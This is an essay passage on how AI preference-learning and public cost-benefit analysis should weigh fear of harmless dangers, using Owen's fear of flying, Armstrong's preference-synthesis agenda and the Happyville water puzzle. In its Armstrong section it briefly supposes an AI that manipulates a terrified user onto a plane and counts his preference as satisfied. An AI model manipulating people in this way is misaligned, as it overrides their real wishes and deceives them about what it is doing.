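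If *V* is 10 and *L* is 10 million, a system that leaves out *F* can explain why she turns back at the edge only if *p* × *L* is more than 10. It concludes that she thinks the chance of collapse is above one in a million, and shows her the engineer's report, which puts the chance at one in a billion. The expected loss from a collapse falls to 0.01, and the system recommends the walk as a gain of nearly 10. If *F* is 30 and the report doesn't change it, the walk leaves her about 20 worse off.

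The system may have corrected a belief she never held. If her fear is an alief or something like an illusion, *p* can be exactly right in her world model while *F* stays at 30. Even if judgement theorists are right and the fear is a false belief, *F* still counts in the sum until she no longer holds that belief. The theories differ on what would lower *F*, but they all accept that she feels it.

A system could learn what keeps the visitor afraid by changing what she sees without changing the risk. Gendler admits she might need to close her eyes to cross the glass bridge, because shutting out the sight would suspend the alief. Laying a carpet over the Skywalk would have a similar effect. If the visitor already knew the glass would hold, but relaxed only once it was carpeted, the sight of the drop must have been keeping her afraid. This wouldn't refute a judgement theorist, who could say that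 the sight prompted the false judgement. But the system would learn that covering the floor helps her more than another safety report.

Visitors to a glass walkway often calm down within a few steps. The Christian Science Monitor's *At Grand Canyon skywalk, controversial twist on eco-tourism* describes people who felt vertigo when they first stepped onto the glass, and some who were soon jumping up and down on it. One of them, Randy Holabird, said that once the floor feels no different from other floors, "you know you're safe and you can enjoy it". His remark fits what a judgement theorist would expect, which is that his fear ended because he learned something. It also fits Gendler's account, on which walking on the glass would have given him new associations, since getting used to something is a way of changing an alief. People with a severe fear of heights mostly don't choose to visit a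 glass walkway over a canyon, so his quick recovery is a poor guide to how long their fear would last.

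## Fear of flying in someone who wants to be rid of it

A person with a severe fear of heights can avoid glass walkways without losing much, but a person with a fear of flying loses more by avoiding planes. Suppose Owen lives in London and his sister lives in Barcelona. He knows that airliners almost never crash, and he doesn't believe his own plane will. He is still terrified from the moment the cabin doors close until the plane lands, and he starts dreading a flight weeks ahead. So he visits her by train, which takes a whole day each way. He hates being like this and would immediately take a pill that removed the fear.

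Owen avoids planes, although they are safe and he wishes he didn't mind flying. A system planning his travel with this information could easily give his avoidance no weight, since both the facts and his own wishes seem to count against it.

### Why the distress counts

The argument against that decision has four steps:

1. Owen's fear on a flight feels bad to him.
2. What feels bad to a person lowers that person's welfare while it lasts, other things being equal.
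3. Both of these are true whether or not the plane is in danger.
4. So a flight costs Owen something even when nothing goes wrong. A model of his welfare that gives his avoidance no weight, and has no other place for the fear, leaves out a cost.

Flying may still be the right choice for Owen, because seeing his sister may be worth the fear. The argument is only that his fear should count in the decision.

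Almost everyone agrees that the fear feels bad. Whether feeling bad lowers a person's welfare depends on what welfare is, and philosophers usually sort the answers into three families. According to hedonism, welfare is the balance of pleasant over unpleasant experience, so feeling bad lowers it by definition, whether or not the fear is baseless.

According to desire theories, people's lives go better the more they get what they want. Owen wants not to be terrified, so the terror counts against flying. A desire theorist and a hedonist could disagree about someone who didn't mind the feeling, but Owen minds it very much. Many desire theorists count only the wants a person would have if they knew the facts and thought clearly, and it takes longer to work out how Owen's fear counts on that version.

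Objective-list theorists hold that some things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Typical goods are friendship and knowledge, and most lists count suffering as bad. A list without suffering would imply that a migraine is bad for someone only because of what it stops them doing, which is hard to believe. If the list also includes seeing the world accurately, Owen's fear may be worse for him than a justified fear would be, because he suffers and also sees flying as more dangerous than it is.

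Owen's distress matters even though the crash he fears doesn't happen. Many people think that a man whose family secretly despises him is not doing as well as he feels, and if happiness that rests on a falsehood is worth less, perhaps distress that rests on a falsehood is less bad. But Owen isn't deceived about the plane, and the deceived man is worse off than he feels because he lacks the affection he is happy about. The equivalent point about Owen is that he doesn't suffer the crash, which a model already reflects by leaving the crash out. Both men's feelings still matter, since the deceived man would be worse off if he were also miserable.

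### Removing preferences that rest on error

Preference laundering means removing the preferences that rest on error before counting a person's preferences. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky uses the word *volition* for the sense in which Fred wants box B. He explains that someone who knows where the diamond is doesn't help Fred by handing him box A.

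Laundering works well here because Fred wanted box A only for the diamond, so once he has box B, he has no reason to miss box A. *On the limits of idealized values* gives a similar example. Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, but the puppy is a robot without consciousness. If Alfred knew this, he would stop caring about it in that way. Owen, however, already knows the truth and is still afraid. Fred would resemble Owen if he knew the diamond was in box B but asked for box A because he was terrified of touching box B. Giving him box B would then frighten him, even though he would get the diamond.

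The economist Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, distinguishes people's actual preferences from their informed ones. As Ng quotes him, informed preferences are those a person would have with all the relevant information and full use of it. Owen's avoidance might pass this test, because he has the information about planes. But Harsanyi also excludes what he calls spurious preferences, which include compulsive behaviour. Owen might well say that he can't help avoiding planes. If that makes his avoidance compulsive, Harsanyi would exclude it even though Owen has made no factual mistake.

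Ng argues in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness* that Harsanyi's reasons for moving from actual to informed preferences also support moving from informed preferences to happiness. A planner who measured welfare by happiness would count Owen's terror directly, however they classified his avoidance of flying.

The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed testing desires by confronting them with the relevant information, a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. Murphy (1999) quotes his definition of an irrational desire as one that can't survive "clear and repeated judgments about established facts". Loeb (1995) describes the process as roughly the greatest possible correction by facts and logic. The test has the odd result that a phobia looks more rational the more stubborn it is. If Owen's aversion to flying faded as he went over the accident statistics, Brandt would call it irrational,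 but if it didn't fade at all, it would pass the test.

Much also depends on which preferences the launderer tests. Owen may want to avoid flying because he doesn't want to die in a crash or because he doesn't want to be terrified, and accident statistics bear only on the first reason. A launderer who treats "doesn't want to fly" as a single preference and discards it also discards the reasonable wish to avoid terror, along with any mistaken one.

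### The fearless passenger and the frightened one

Suppose the launderer imagines an Owen so rational that he has no phobia. Suppose also that a visit to Barcelona is worth 100 units of benefit. The ordinary nuisance of two flights takes away 5 units, the two days on trains take away 25, and the real Owen's fear takes away 60 if he flies.

| | Value of going by plane | Value of going by train |
|---|---|---|
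| Imagined Owen, who has no fear | 95 | 75 |
| Actual Owen | 35 | 75 |

The imagined Owen, who has no fear of flying, prefers to fly, but the actual Owen has to board the plane, and flying leaves him 40 units worse off than the train would. The imagined Owen also has no interest in treatment because he doesn't need it, so a system that considered only his preferences would put no value on the help the actual Owen most wants.

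Philosophers call this sort of mistake the conditional fallacy. It means defining what is true of something by what would be true of it in conditions that would change it. The blog post *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) examines an attempt to avoid the problem by asking the idealised person a different question.

*Moral Realism* (Railton 1986) starts with an actual person, A, and imagines a version of him, A+, who has unlimited powers of thought and imagination and full information about himself and his circumstances. Railton then asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's actual condition. What A+ wants for himself is a poor guide to what is good for A. For example, A+ wants no more information because he already has it all, while A might benefit greatly from more.

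Railton's own example is a traveller called Lonnie, who feels ill and homesick and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, a fully informed version of him, knows this and knows that clear liquids would help. He takes into account exactly how distasteful Lonnie would find them, and still advises him to drink them.

An Owen-Plus would know both the chance of a crash and what two hours in the air would be like for Owen. For an ordinary visit, he would probably tell Owen to take the train. If Owen's sister were in hospital and might die before the train arrived, he would probably tell Owen to fly despite the fear. Railton distinguishes what is *a* good for someone from what is *the* good for them, all things considered. Escaping terror is a good for Owen even when flying is best for him overall.

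Rosati (1995) calls theories of this kind "Ideal Advisor" accounts, and remarks that people may be unable to use the standard to make their own choices. The adviser might also judge unfairly. Railton concedes that A+ might be unable to set aside his own desires. If Owen-Plus had lost the fear in becoming so rational, he might underrate it, as adults underrate a child's fear of the dark. Railton requires the adviser's knowledge of himself to be vivid, but it isn't clear that anyone can know a terror vividly without feeling some of it.

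However, Railton's theory depends less on the imaginary adviser, Lonnie-Plus, than it seems to. Railton thinks that facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and circumstances make clear liquids good for Lonnie, and that Lonnie-Plus recommends them because of those facts. A travel planner therefore needs to know how frightened Owen actually gets, but it doesn't need to simulate an ideal Owen.

### Whether there is a rational Owen to recover

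Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, doubt that there are underlying preferences for launderers to uncover. They call a common method in behavioural economics preference purification. The economist treats a person's inconsistent choices as mistakes, works out what the person would have chosen without errors of reasoning, and measures welfare by those corrected choices. Infante and colleagues argue that this method treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Nobody has explained how this inner agent reasons, or why its preferences should be consistent.

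In one experiment, students who had been given a mug asked a median of $7.12 to sell it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at only $3.12. No fact shows which valuation is mistaken, though the difference looks irrational. In another experiment, workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. They were more likely to pick an unhealthy one if they chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungry, than if they chose just after lunch.

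The value Owen puts on his fear could shift in the same way. He might agree to fly if it saved him £80 when he is at his kitchen table in January, but pay £500 to go home once he is at the departure gate. A planner can't use accident statistics to decide which figure to use.

Infante and colleagues also imagine Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. They give him Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control, but leave his feelings unchanged, and call the result SuperReasoner. He still feels drawn to whatever is at the front. If reasoning doesn't settle whether cake or fruit is more valuable, he breaks no rule by following that feeling, so a perfectly rational Joe may be as inconsistent as the real one. If Owen were improved in the same way, he would have the self-control to board the plane, but he would still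 be terrified because his feelings would be unchanged.

Some of the methods that Infante and colleagues review would treat Owen quite differently from others. Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin infer people's beliefs from how they bet, and work out what those people would choose if their beliefs were correct. Owen already bets correctly, so this would change nothing. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel suggest ignoring choices that people make in conditions that impair their thinking. Panic at a departure gate plausibly impairs thinking, so a planner following them might discard the choice that showed Owen's fear most clearly.

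The critique weakens the hope of putting an exact price on the fear more than it weakens the claim that the fear counts. Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are uncontroversial, such as paying more than necessary for the same energy because the tariffs are complicated. An exaggerated estimate of the chance of a crash seems similar, because it can be compared with an objective frequency. They also say that a two-year-old's wish for chocolate isn't a mistake, even if a parent is right to limit it, because the child wants an experience that really is pleasurable. By the same reasoning, Owen's wish to escape an experience that really is horrible isn't a mistake either.

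*The Econ within or the Econ above* offers a defence of purification that distinguishes procedural rationality, roughly how well a person reasons, from structural rationality, roughly whether their attitudes fit together. If purification needs only structural rationality, an economist can point out that Owen's attitudes clash without claiming that there is a calm Owen inside him. But Owen could remove the clash either by losing his fear or by ceasing to care about Barcelona, and consistency alone is no reason to prefer one to the other.

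The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whom Infante and colleagues had criticised for endorsing purification, also replied to them. In their answer, *‘On the Econ within’*, they acknowledge that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they were attacking. Thoma (2020) finds their critique powerful, but it leaves economists with the problem purification was meant to solve, which is how to measure the welfare of people whose choices conflict without simply overruling them.

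### What Armstrong's agenda implies for Owen

In 2019, Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, published a research agenda for combining a person's preferences into a utility function, a single scale of how good each outcome is for that person. He starts from "partial preferences", which are judgements, within someone's mental picture of a situation, that one possibility is better than another when everything else stays the same. For example, someone may not want to walk down an alley for fear of being mugged. Armstrong looks for these preferences inside the mind because behaviour alone can't show what a person prefers.

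Armstrong removes or qualifies preferences that rest on false beliefs. If someone wants to protect trees because they think trees can think, Armstrong would keep only a preference about what to do if trees could think. If someone wants to date a particular person in the deluded hope of becoming happy and respected, the AI would keep the wishes for happiness and respect but steer them away from that person. In *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong*, a September 2019 interview from the Future of Life Institute, he accepts that some preferences will inevitably change or disappear in this way, but he wants to respect the ones people start with as far as possible. A passenger who thinks the plane will crash would be left with a preference against boarding planes that will crash, but Owen doesn't hold that belief, so there is nothing to correct in his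 case.

The agenda also covers aliefs, the automatic responses that Gendler described in people on the Skywalk. Armstrong suggests treating them as subconscious partial preferences. He sees little difficulty when people approve of their aliefs, as with the fear of touching fire. He calls a fear of flying "more tricky" when the person doesn't want to have it, and he gives no rule for that case.

Other parts of the agenda come closer to an answer. Armstrong's utility function covers states of the person as well as states of the world, and one of his examples is being satisfied with life. Two hours of terror are a state of Owen, so they can lower his utility even on a safe plane, but only if he has a preference about them. Armstrong would find out what people prefer by asking short hypothetical questions that don't put them in an unusual frame of mind. Owen would say he would rather be calm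 on a flight than terrified, so his distress would count, but only because he dislikes it. A man who thought he deserved to be frightened might answer differently.

The amount of fear Owen expects might need correcting too. Armstrong thinks people are factually wrong when they imagine a lasting satisfaction they won't feel. The same goes for fear, since people with phobias often expect more of it than they end up feeling. If Owen expects his fear to lower his welfare by 60 but it will lower it by only 45, the value of going by plane rises from 35 to 50, which is still less than the train's 75.

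Armstrong then lets people's wishes about their own preferences raise or lower the weight of those preferences. Owen wishes he weren't afraid of flying. One way to use that wish is to record his avoidance as a single preference with a weight of 60 and let the wish cut that weight to 15. Flying is now worth 80 to him, more than the train, so the system books a flight. But it has treated his wish to lose the fear as if he had already lost it, and he spends the flight as terrified as before.

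The alternative is to apply Owen's wish to the state of being afraid. A flight before treatment would still have a welfare cost of 60, but a future in which he flies calmly would become more valuable, and so would treatment. Armstrong doesn't choose between these readings. The second seems better because he already counts states of the person and gives a separate role to preferences about what sort of person to be. He also says that a weak wish about one's preferences need not overrule a strong ordinary preference, which would give Owen's aversion to terror some protection even if a system mistakenly cut its weight.

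In *The low cost of human preference incoherence*, Armstrong writes that he fears losing a valid preference more than mistakenly treating a bias as a preference. He lists the fear of flying as one of the few biases with a large cost, but expects a capable AI to satisfy most biases at low cost. For example, an AI could respond to the fear of terrorism with spectacular security measures that make people feel safer, while giving deaths from terrorism very little extra priority over other deaths. For Owen, the low-cost measure might be a well-planned train journey.

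Armstrong adds that such an AI would respect the bias only as much as it had to. One reader commented that an AI able to get around people's biases might also get around their preferences. For example, an AI that treated Owen's reluctance to fly as a bias might find a clever way to get him onto the plane and count the problem as solved, even though he was terrified.

Infante and colleagues' objection doesn't directly apply to the agenda, because Armstrong says he is constructing a utility function, not discovering one. But then the designers would have to look at how Owen feels on the plane to tell whether they have used his wish badly, because they have no hidden set of true preferences to check against.

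Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue more broadly, in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, that preferences are the wrong starting point. In their view, people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and an AI assistant should follow the standards of a good assistant instead of trying to match its user's preferences. A good human assistant who knew why Owen took the train would be unlikely to book him a flight without asking, and might mention that treatment exists. This approach avoids deciding how much weight Owen's wish should carry, but the assistant would still need to find out that he was frightened.

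### A rider who enjoys the fear

Armstrong contrasts the unwanted fear of flying with fairground rides. Rides are extremely safe, and nobody wants to be crippled with fear at the thought of going on one, but people don't want them to feel bland and safe either. Like Owen, a roller-coaster rider may know that she is safe and still automatically sense danger, but she wants that feeling and has queued for an hour to get it.

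A system that removed every feeling that conflicted with the facts would rid Owen of his fear of flying, as he wants, but it would also ruin the ride for the woman who enjoys roller-coasters. Counting every false sense of danger as suffering would lead it to keep her away from the fairground. Armstrong says elsewhere that the factual question about roller-coasters is easy, because they are safe. It is harder to change the feeling of danger without losing the enjoyment.

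Hedonists and desire theorists can agree about a rider who enjoys every second. Other riders feel awful at the top of the first drop and are glad of it afterwards. This is consistent with the claim that what feels bad lowers a person's welfare while it lasts, because a few bad seconds can be part of a ride that is well worth having. Owen's sense of danger is as mistaken as the rider's, so a planner can't use the mistake to work out how much the fear lowers either person's welfare. It would learn more by offering them both the pill that removes fear, which Owen would take before his next flight and the rider would give back.

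## Happyville, the town that fears harmless water

Owen can decide for himself whether avoiding a flight is worth a day on a train, but a government often has to decide for a whole town, which may be afraid of something harmless. *Trouble in Happyville* (Portney, 1992) described such a case in two pages and asked readers to write in with their answers. Paul Portney was an economist and vice president of the Washington research institute Resources for the Future, and he had already tried the problem on his colleagues there.

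In the story, you are the Director of Environmental Protection in Happyville, a community of 1,000 adults. The drinking water contains a naturally occurring substance, and every resident believes it may be causing the town's above-average cancer rate. They insist that you install a very expensive treatment system to remove it. You know that each of them is willing to pay $1,000 a year for this.

You have also asked the ten best risk assessors in the world to test the substance. Several of them work for an activist group called Campaign Against Environmental Cancer. None of the ten finds any sign that it causes cancer, even at much higher doses than the residents receive. They tell you that nobody could ever prove the substance harmless, but that they would stake their professional reputations that it is. You have explained this to the residents repeatedly and skilfully, but they are deeply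 sceptical of all government officials, so they remain unconvinced and "truly frightened".

Portney first asks whether the annual benefits of removing the substance are $1,000,000, zero, or some number in between. He reminds non-economists that economists generally measure benefits by what people are willing to pay. He then supposes instead that the substance comes from industrial pollution, that the $1,000 figure comes from a state-of-the-art survey, and that someone has sued the polluter. His second question is whether a reader who answered $1,000,000 to the first would also make the polluter pay $1,000,000 a year in damages.

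He found his colleagues' replies interesting and sometimes surprising, but didn't report them. He planned to summarise readers' replies in a later issue. RePEc, an online index of economics research, lists the journal's contents up to the third issue of 1993, and none of the listed titles mentions a summary. A few entries for the section where the puzzle appeared give no topic, so the summary may be among them.

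Owen accepts the accident statistics and is terrified anyway, whereas the residents reject the evidence because they distrust the person presenting it, and so mistakenly believe that their water may cause cancer. Their fear is probably not a phobia, since anyone with that belief has an ordinary reason to be afraid. But the Director, like Owen's travel planner, still has to decide how to count real fear of an imaginary danger.

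### What the residents are paying for

The argument for valuing the treatment at $1,000,000 a year is that the residents all want it and would be spending their own money. An economist who values a park by what visitors would pay to enter doesn't check whether they are right to like it. If the treatment system costs less than $1,000,000 a year, every resident could pay a share of the cost and believe the treatment was worth more than they paid.

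However, they would think so partly because they expect the system to prevent cancers, which it won't. Yudkowsky's Fred was just as willing to choose box A when the diamond was in box B. The Director might reasonably believe that a town is entitled to buy a treatment system with its own money, but that doesn't make the system worth its price.

The chance that the experts are wrong makes cleaning the water worth much less than $1,000,000. Suppose that residents pay $800 of their $1,000 for protection from cancer, and that the Director sees a 1% chance that the residents are right about the danger and the ten assessors are wrong. The protection is then worth about 1% of $800,000, or $8,000 a year. The town's cancer rate adds little to the case for cleaning the water. If a town of this size expects five new cases a year, chance alone will give it eight or more in roughly one year out of eight.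 And if something else in Happyville is causing cancer, cleaning the water won't remove it.

Someone who answers zero can say that removing a harmless substance prevents no illness, and that the residents would pay nothing for it if they knew the facts. Preference laundering also leads to zero. But as with Owen, it replaces the frightened residents with hypothetical ones who are informed and calm.

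An answer in between comes from splitting each resident's payment into two parts:

willingness to pay = payment for a lower risk of cancer + payment for relief from fear

The treatment system doesn't lower the risk, because the risk was already zero or close to it, but it may well relieve the fear. If $800 is for reducing the risk and $200 is for relieving the fear, the benefit to the town is $200 × 1,000, or $200,000 a year.

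The residents get that relief only if the system calms them. People who don't believe officials about the water may not believe them about the filters either. Some could take the building work as proof that the water was dangerous all along, and start worrying about the years they spent drinking it. Their request for the system suggests that most of them expect it to reassure them, but they could be wrong.

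The Director would also have difficulty finding out how much of the $1,000 is for relief. He could ask a resident what she would pay for a pill that removed her fear and left the water as it is. She might well say she would pay nothing, because she thinks the water is poisonous and wouldn't want to feel calm about it. The Director could conclude from her answer that she thinks her fear is useful, but not that it does her no harm.

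The relief could also be worth more than $1,000. A resident who thinks only about cancer when she names her price may overlook how much better she would sleep. A poor resident may name a low price because she has little money, even if she is very frightened. The true benefit could therefore fall outside Portney's range, although for most residents it is probably within it.

If relief were all that mattered, the Director could save money by putting up an empty building that hums and telling everyone it cleans the water. Armstrong's spectacular security measures against terrorism also work by making people feel safer, but they don't require a lie. If the residents discovered the building was empty, they would be as frightened as before and would have a much better reason to distrust officials. Even if they never found out, the Director would have taken their money under false pretences. So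 the Director can count the fear as a welfare cost and still rule out some ways of reducing it.

### Why a Director who ignores the fear might still treat the water

Salanié and Treich (2009), in *Regulation in Happyville*, compare two benevolent Directors. The populist Director maximises social welfare based on the citizens' pessimistic beliefs, while the paternalistic Director uses his own beliefs, which are correct. The populist Director would invest in cleaning the water. Salanié and Treich find that the paternalistic Director may do so too, because he has to take into account how citizens respond to regulation.

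Suppose each resident buys bottled water out of fear, and the extra expense and bother leave her $300 a year worse off. The Director knows that the tap water is harmless and the $300 is wasted, but he can't persuade anyone to stop buying bottled water. If treating the tap water costs $250 per resident and would get people to drink it again, he should treat it. Each resident would be $50 better off, even though the treatment prevents no cancer and he has given no weight to how anyone feels.

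If residents thought $300 of bottled water removed the whole danger, they wouldn't pay $1,000 for a treatment system. They must therefore think bottled water leaves much of the danger in place, perhaps because they still cook and wash with tap water. With these invented figures, the $1,000 now has three parts.

| What each resident pays for | Amount | Does the treatment system provide it? |
|---|---|---|
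| Less risk of cancer | $500 | No, because the water was already safe |
| No more need to buy bottled water | $300 | Yes, if she goes back to the tap |
| Relief from fear | $200 | Yes, if the system calms her |

A Director who counts only cancers would pay nothing for the system. If he also considers what the residents do, he would pay up to $300,000 a year, and if he considers how they feel as well, up to $500,000. A populist would pay up to the full $1,000,000.

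The same reasoning applies to Ruth, who is safe from the terrier but steps between moving cars to avoid it. A council that gave no weight to her fear could still put in a pedestrian crossing.

An argument from behaviour leaves out people who are afraid but do nothing about it. A resident who can't afford bottled water may be the most frightened person in town, but she drinks from the tap every day and will still do so after the Director treats the water. A calculation based only on behaviour therefore counts no benefit for her. The argument still appeals to people who are reluctant to put feelings into public accounts, because receipts for bottled water are easier to check than feelings.

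In *Mad Cows, Terrorism and Junk Food* (2008), the economist Olof Johansson-Stenman treats a person's well-being as depending on both the objective risk and the risk as the person perceives it. The perceived risk matters because people suffer when they worry about it, and because it leads them to make choices that a government may want to correct.

### The price of a day of fear

*Fear Assessment* (Adler, 2004) proposes a way for governments to count the fear itself. When American regulators such as the Environmental Protection Agency weigh the costs and benefits of a rule, they commonly count deaths, illnesses and injuries, but almost never fear or anxiety. Adler, a legal scholar, finds this puzzling because fear makes people's lives worse, and the public often fears the things these agencies regulate. Economists have put prices on beautiful views and the survival of species, but have written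 almost nothing about the price of fear.

He would treat fear as agencies already treat headaches and coughs. The agency predicts how many days of fear a rule would prevent, then multiplies that number by a standard price:

benefit from less fear = days of fear prevented × price of a day of fear

If each resident of Happyville spends 20 days a year in fear of the water, and each day of fear is valued at $10, the treatment system prevents 20,000 days of fear, worth $200,000 a year. The value of preventing a day of fear is the same whether or not the water is dangerous. Adler considers irrational fears real harms to the people who have them.

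An agency could instead try to include fear in the value it places on preventing a death. Regulators estimate that value from what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $80 to reduce their own risk of dying by one in 100,000, they would together pay $8 million to prevent one death on average. For a cause of death that people particularly dread, the agency could add a premium for fear and use, say, $12 million.

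Adler thinks it is a mistake to bundle fear and death into a single value per death, and Happyville shows one reason why. The treatment system prevents no deaths, so at $12 million per death its benefit is zero, and the town's fear is not counted. The premium can also count fear that nobody felt. If a dangerous gas were leaking into homes unnoticed, the agency would still add $4 million per death for fear.

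An agency that uses separate prices can still double count. If the price of a death already includes a premium for fear, adding the days of fear counts the same fear twice. The bottled water could also be counted twice. Adler says that the price of a day of fear may need to cover what the fear leads to, as well as how bad it feels. In Happyville, fear leads people to buy bottled water, so the Director should include the $300 either in the price of the fear or on a separate line, but not both.

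Adler would price a day of fear by interviewing people about what they would pay to avoid one. He thinks this works better than inferring a price from their behavior. A resident's spending on bottled water, for instance, reflects both her belief about cancer and her dislike of being afraid, and the amount she spends doesn't show how much is due to each.

Ideally, he would interview calm people. A frightened resident would probably name a price for being safe from cancer, whereas a calm one could think about the fear on its own. But calm people may underestimate how bad fear is, as Owen might at his kitchen table. It might be better to interview people who are calm now but remember a recent fright.

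Health economists often use another measure, the quality-adjusted life year, which is a year of life weighted by how good the person's state is. Adler accepts that interviews based on this measure can help, but only if the scale covers everything that makes a life go well. On a scale that covered only physical health, a fit but terrified resident would score as highly as a fit and calm one.

### Cheaper remedies and people who spread fear

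One objection to Adler's proposal is that a government can reduce a mistaken fear more cheaply by telling people the truth. He replies that this is a reason to consider more options, but that fear should still count when comparing them. The Happyville figures support him. Suppose the treatment system costs $400,000 a year. The residents distrust officials, but they might listen to the Campaign Against Environmental Cancer, whose own risk assessors found the water harmless. If the Director paid the group $20,000 a year to explain the results, and it convinced half the town, the options would compare as follows.

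| Option | Yearly cost | Yearly benefit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the water | $400,000 | $500,000 | $100,000 |
| Pay the activists to explain the results | $20,000 | $250,000 | $230,000 |

Each reassured resident saves $300 on bottled water and gains $200 of relief. Once the activists had convinced half the town that the water was harmless, treating it would help only the other half. It would bring them $250,000 a year in benefits and cost $400,000, so the Director wouldn't do it. He can work this out only because he has put a value on the fear. If he counted only cancers, he would have no reason to pay for the explanation either.

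A trusted messenger wouldn't help Owen, who already believes the facts.

Another objection is that counting fear rewards people who spread it. A company that wants to sell Happyville its treatment system could start a rumour about the water, and the more people the rumour frightened, the more the system would appear to be worth. Adler considers whether his proposal would increase fear overall by strengthening this incentive, and thinks the concern is overblown.

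He may be right, but the company does have an incentive to frighten people. It gains even if the Director ignores their fear, because frightened people buy filters for their own kitchens. If the Director counts fear, the company also has a chance of a public contract. Each newly frightened resident then adds $1,000 to the contract's benefits if he counts everything she is willing to pay, or $500 if he leaves out the imaginary cancers. A Director who counted only real cancers would give the company no reward, but he would also ignore everyone the rumour had frightened.

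Counting fear as a harm also gives a government a reason to act against people who spread false alarms, because it can estimate the damage they do. Suppose a rumour frightens 1,000 people for 20 days each. An account that includes only deaths and injuries would record no harm. If each person's day of fear is valued at $10, the rumour does $200,000 worth of harm, not including what people spend on bottled water.

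The objection is harder to answer when somebody else pays. Happyville's residents would pay for their own treatment system, so they would gain little by exaggerating their fear. If the national government paid for treatment in any town whose residents were frightened enough, people in every town would have a reason to exaggerate.

Adler also answers practical objections. Measuring fear takes time and money, so an agency could limit this to cases where the likely benefits of knowing outweigh the effort. Some fears come at least partly from people's political views, as in Happyville, where the fear persists because residents distrust officials. He would count these too, because a person's politics don't make fear any less bad for her.

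Adler's position lies between two standard views of risk regulation. On one, regulators should concentrate on preventing deaths, illnesses and injuries, and should ignore popular fear. On the other, what the public thinks is dangerous should decide what the government regulates. Adler calls his view technocratic because experts would still do the calculations and would not defer to the residents' estimate of the danger. They would count the residents' fear as one of the water's effects, but in some cases removing that fear would cost too much.

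The legal scholar Cass Sunstein reached a similar conclusion in *Terrorism and Probability Neglect* (2003), although he was more worried about governments giving in to panic. He argues that people with strong feelings about a risk tend to ignore how unlikely it is, and that a government should generally respond by informing them, not by catering to their excessive fear. If information won't help, however, he thinks the government should act when the benefits outweigh the costs, because even excessive fear is a serious problem and can cause others. The Director has already tried information, so Sunstein would advise comparing the costs and benefits of treating the water, counting the reduction in fear as a benefit.

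### What people say they would pay

Portney simplified his first question by assuming that the Director knows what residents would truly pay. Real regulators usually rely on surveys. In *The Perception and Excessive Valuation of Small, Publicized Drinking Water Risks*, Viscusi, Huber and Bell (2020) surveyed the public about three worries that could well arise in Happyville: bisphenol A from plastic bottles, the herbicide atrazine in drinking water, and traces of prescription drugs in water.

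As one would expect of people paying for safety, those who believed they faced high risks from water generally also believed the risks applied to them and, given that belief, were willing to pay more to limit them. But even people who were unsure whether they were exposed said they would pay inordinately large amounts. Viscusi and colleagues conclude that these amounts may not reliably measure the actual benefits.

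Fear is only one possible explanation for the excess. Someone who doubts that there is any atrazine in her water, but would still pay a lot to remove it, may be paying to stop worrying. She might also dislike not knowing the risk, which isn't quite the same as fearing it, or she may have given little thought to an amount that nobody was going to collect. The fearful students in Amsterdam gave much lower estimates of danger when a prize depended on accuracy, and people might similarly name lower prices if they had to pay them.

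The finding is a problem for Adler too, because he would also get his price from a survey. But his question should be easier to answer. Most people have had a day spoiled by worry and can compare it with a day spoiled by a headache, while few have had to decide what a tiny, uncertain reduction in risk is worth. He also needs only a standard price for a day of fear, which an agency could check and reuse instead of running a new survey for every chemical that makes the news.

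### Making the polluter pay

Portney's second question tests whether people who answered $1,000,000 mean it. If the substance in its water makes the town $1,000,000 a year worse off, a polluter who put it there has apparently done that much damage each year. Many people who would let the residents buy a treatment system would hesitate to charge the polluter that much for a harmless substance.

They can consistently hesitate if they answered $1,000,000 because the residents may spend their own money as they like, since the company hasn't agreed to spend anything. But that justifies letting the residents have the system, and doesn't show that its benefits come to $1,000,000. Someone who thought removal was worth that much to the town would find it harder to explain why the polluter should pay less.

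With the figures above, the company would owe nothing for the $500 that each resident would pay to avoid cancer, because it hasn't raised anyone's risk. The bottled water and the fear are real losses, together worth $500,000 a year. The residents wouldn't have suffered them if the company had kept its waste out of the water. It is less clear whether the company should pay for all of these losses, since the fear continues partly because residents distrust officials, and the company may not have caused that distrust.

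The company has a weaker excuse for the period before the tests. Nobody yet knew that the substance was harmless, and it was reasonable for residents to fear the company's industrial waste in their drinking water. A judge might therefore award damages for the fear they felt until the ten assessors reported, and little or nothing for later years. Courts have decided real disputes about fears of this kind.

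Awarding the town damages every year for as long as it stays frightened would also give residents a financial reason to stay afraid. A resident who came to believe the assessors would feel better and stop buying bottled water, but she would lose her share of the damages. If she instead received a single payment for the fear she had already suffered, she could change her mind without losing that money.

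## Court cases about fear without danger

A court that hears a dispute like Happyville's has to decide whether people are frightened. It may also have to decide whether their fear is reasonable, whether it has caused a measurable loss, and whether the defendant should pay for that loss. American judges have answered these questions differently in cases about a hospital, a power line, polluted wells and a nuclear reactor.

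### Fear that lowers the price of land

In November 1909, Benjamin Paschall opened a private sanitarium for up to ten tuberculosis patients in a cottage in a residential part of Seattle. The owners of a $2,000 property across the alley sued to close it. The trial judge found that nobody could catch the disease from more than about three feet away, that Paschall ran the place carefully, and that the neighbours were in no danger. He also found that the public dreaded tuberculosis, and that the sanitarium would reduce the value of the neighbours' property by a third to a half. He dismissed the case because he thought any loss they suffered was not the result of a legal wrong.

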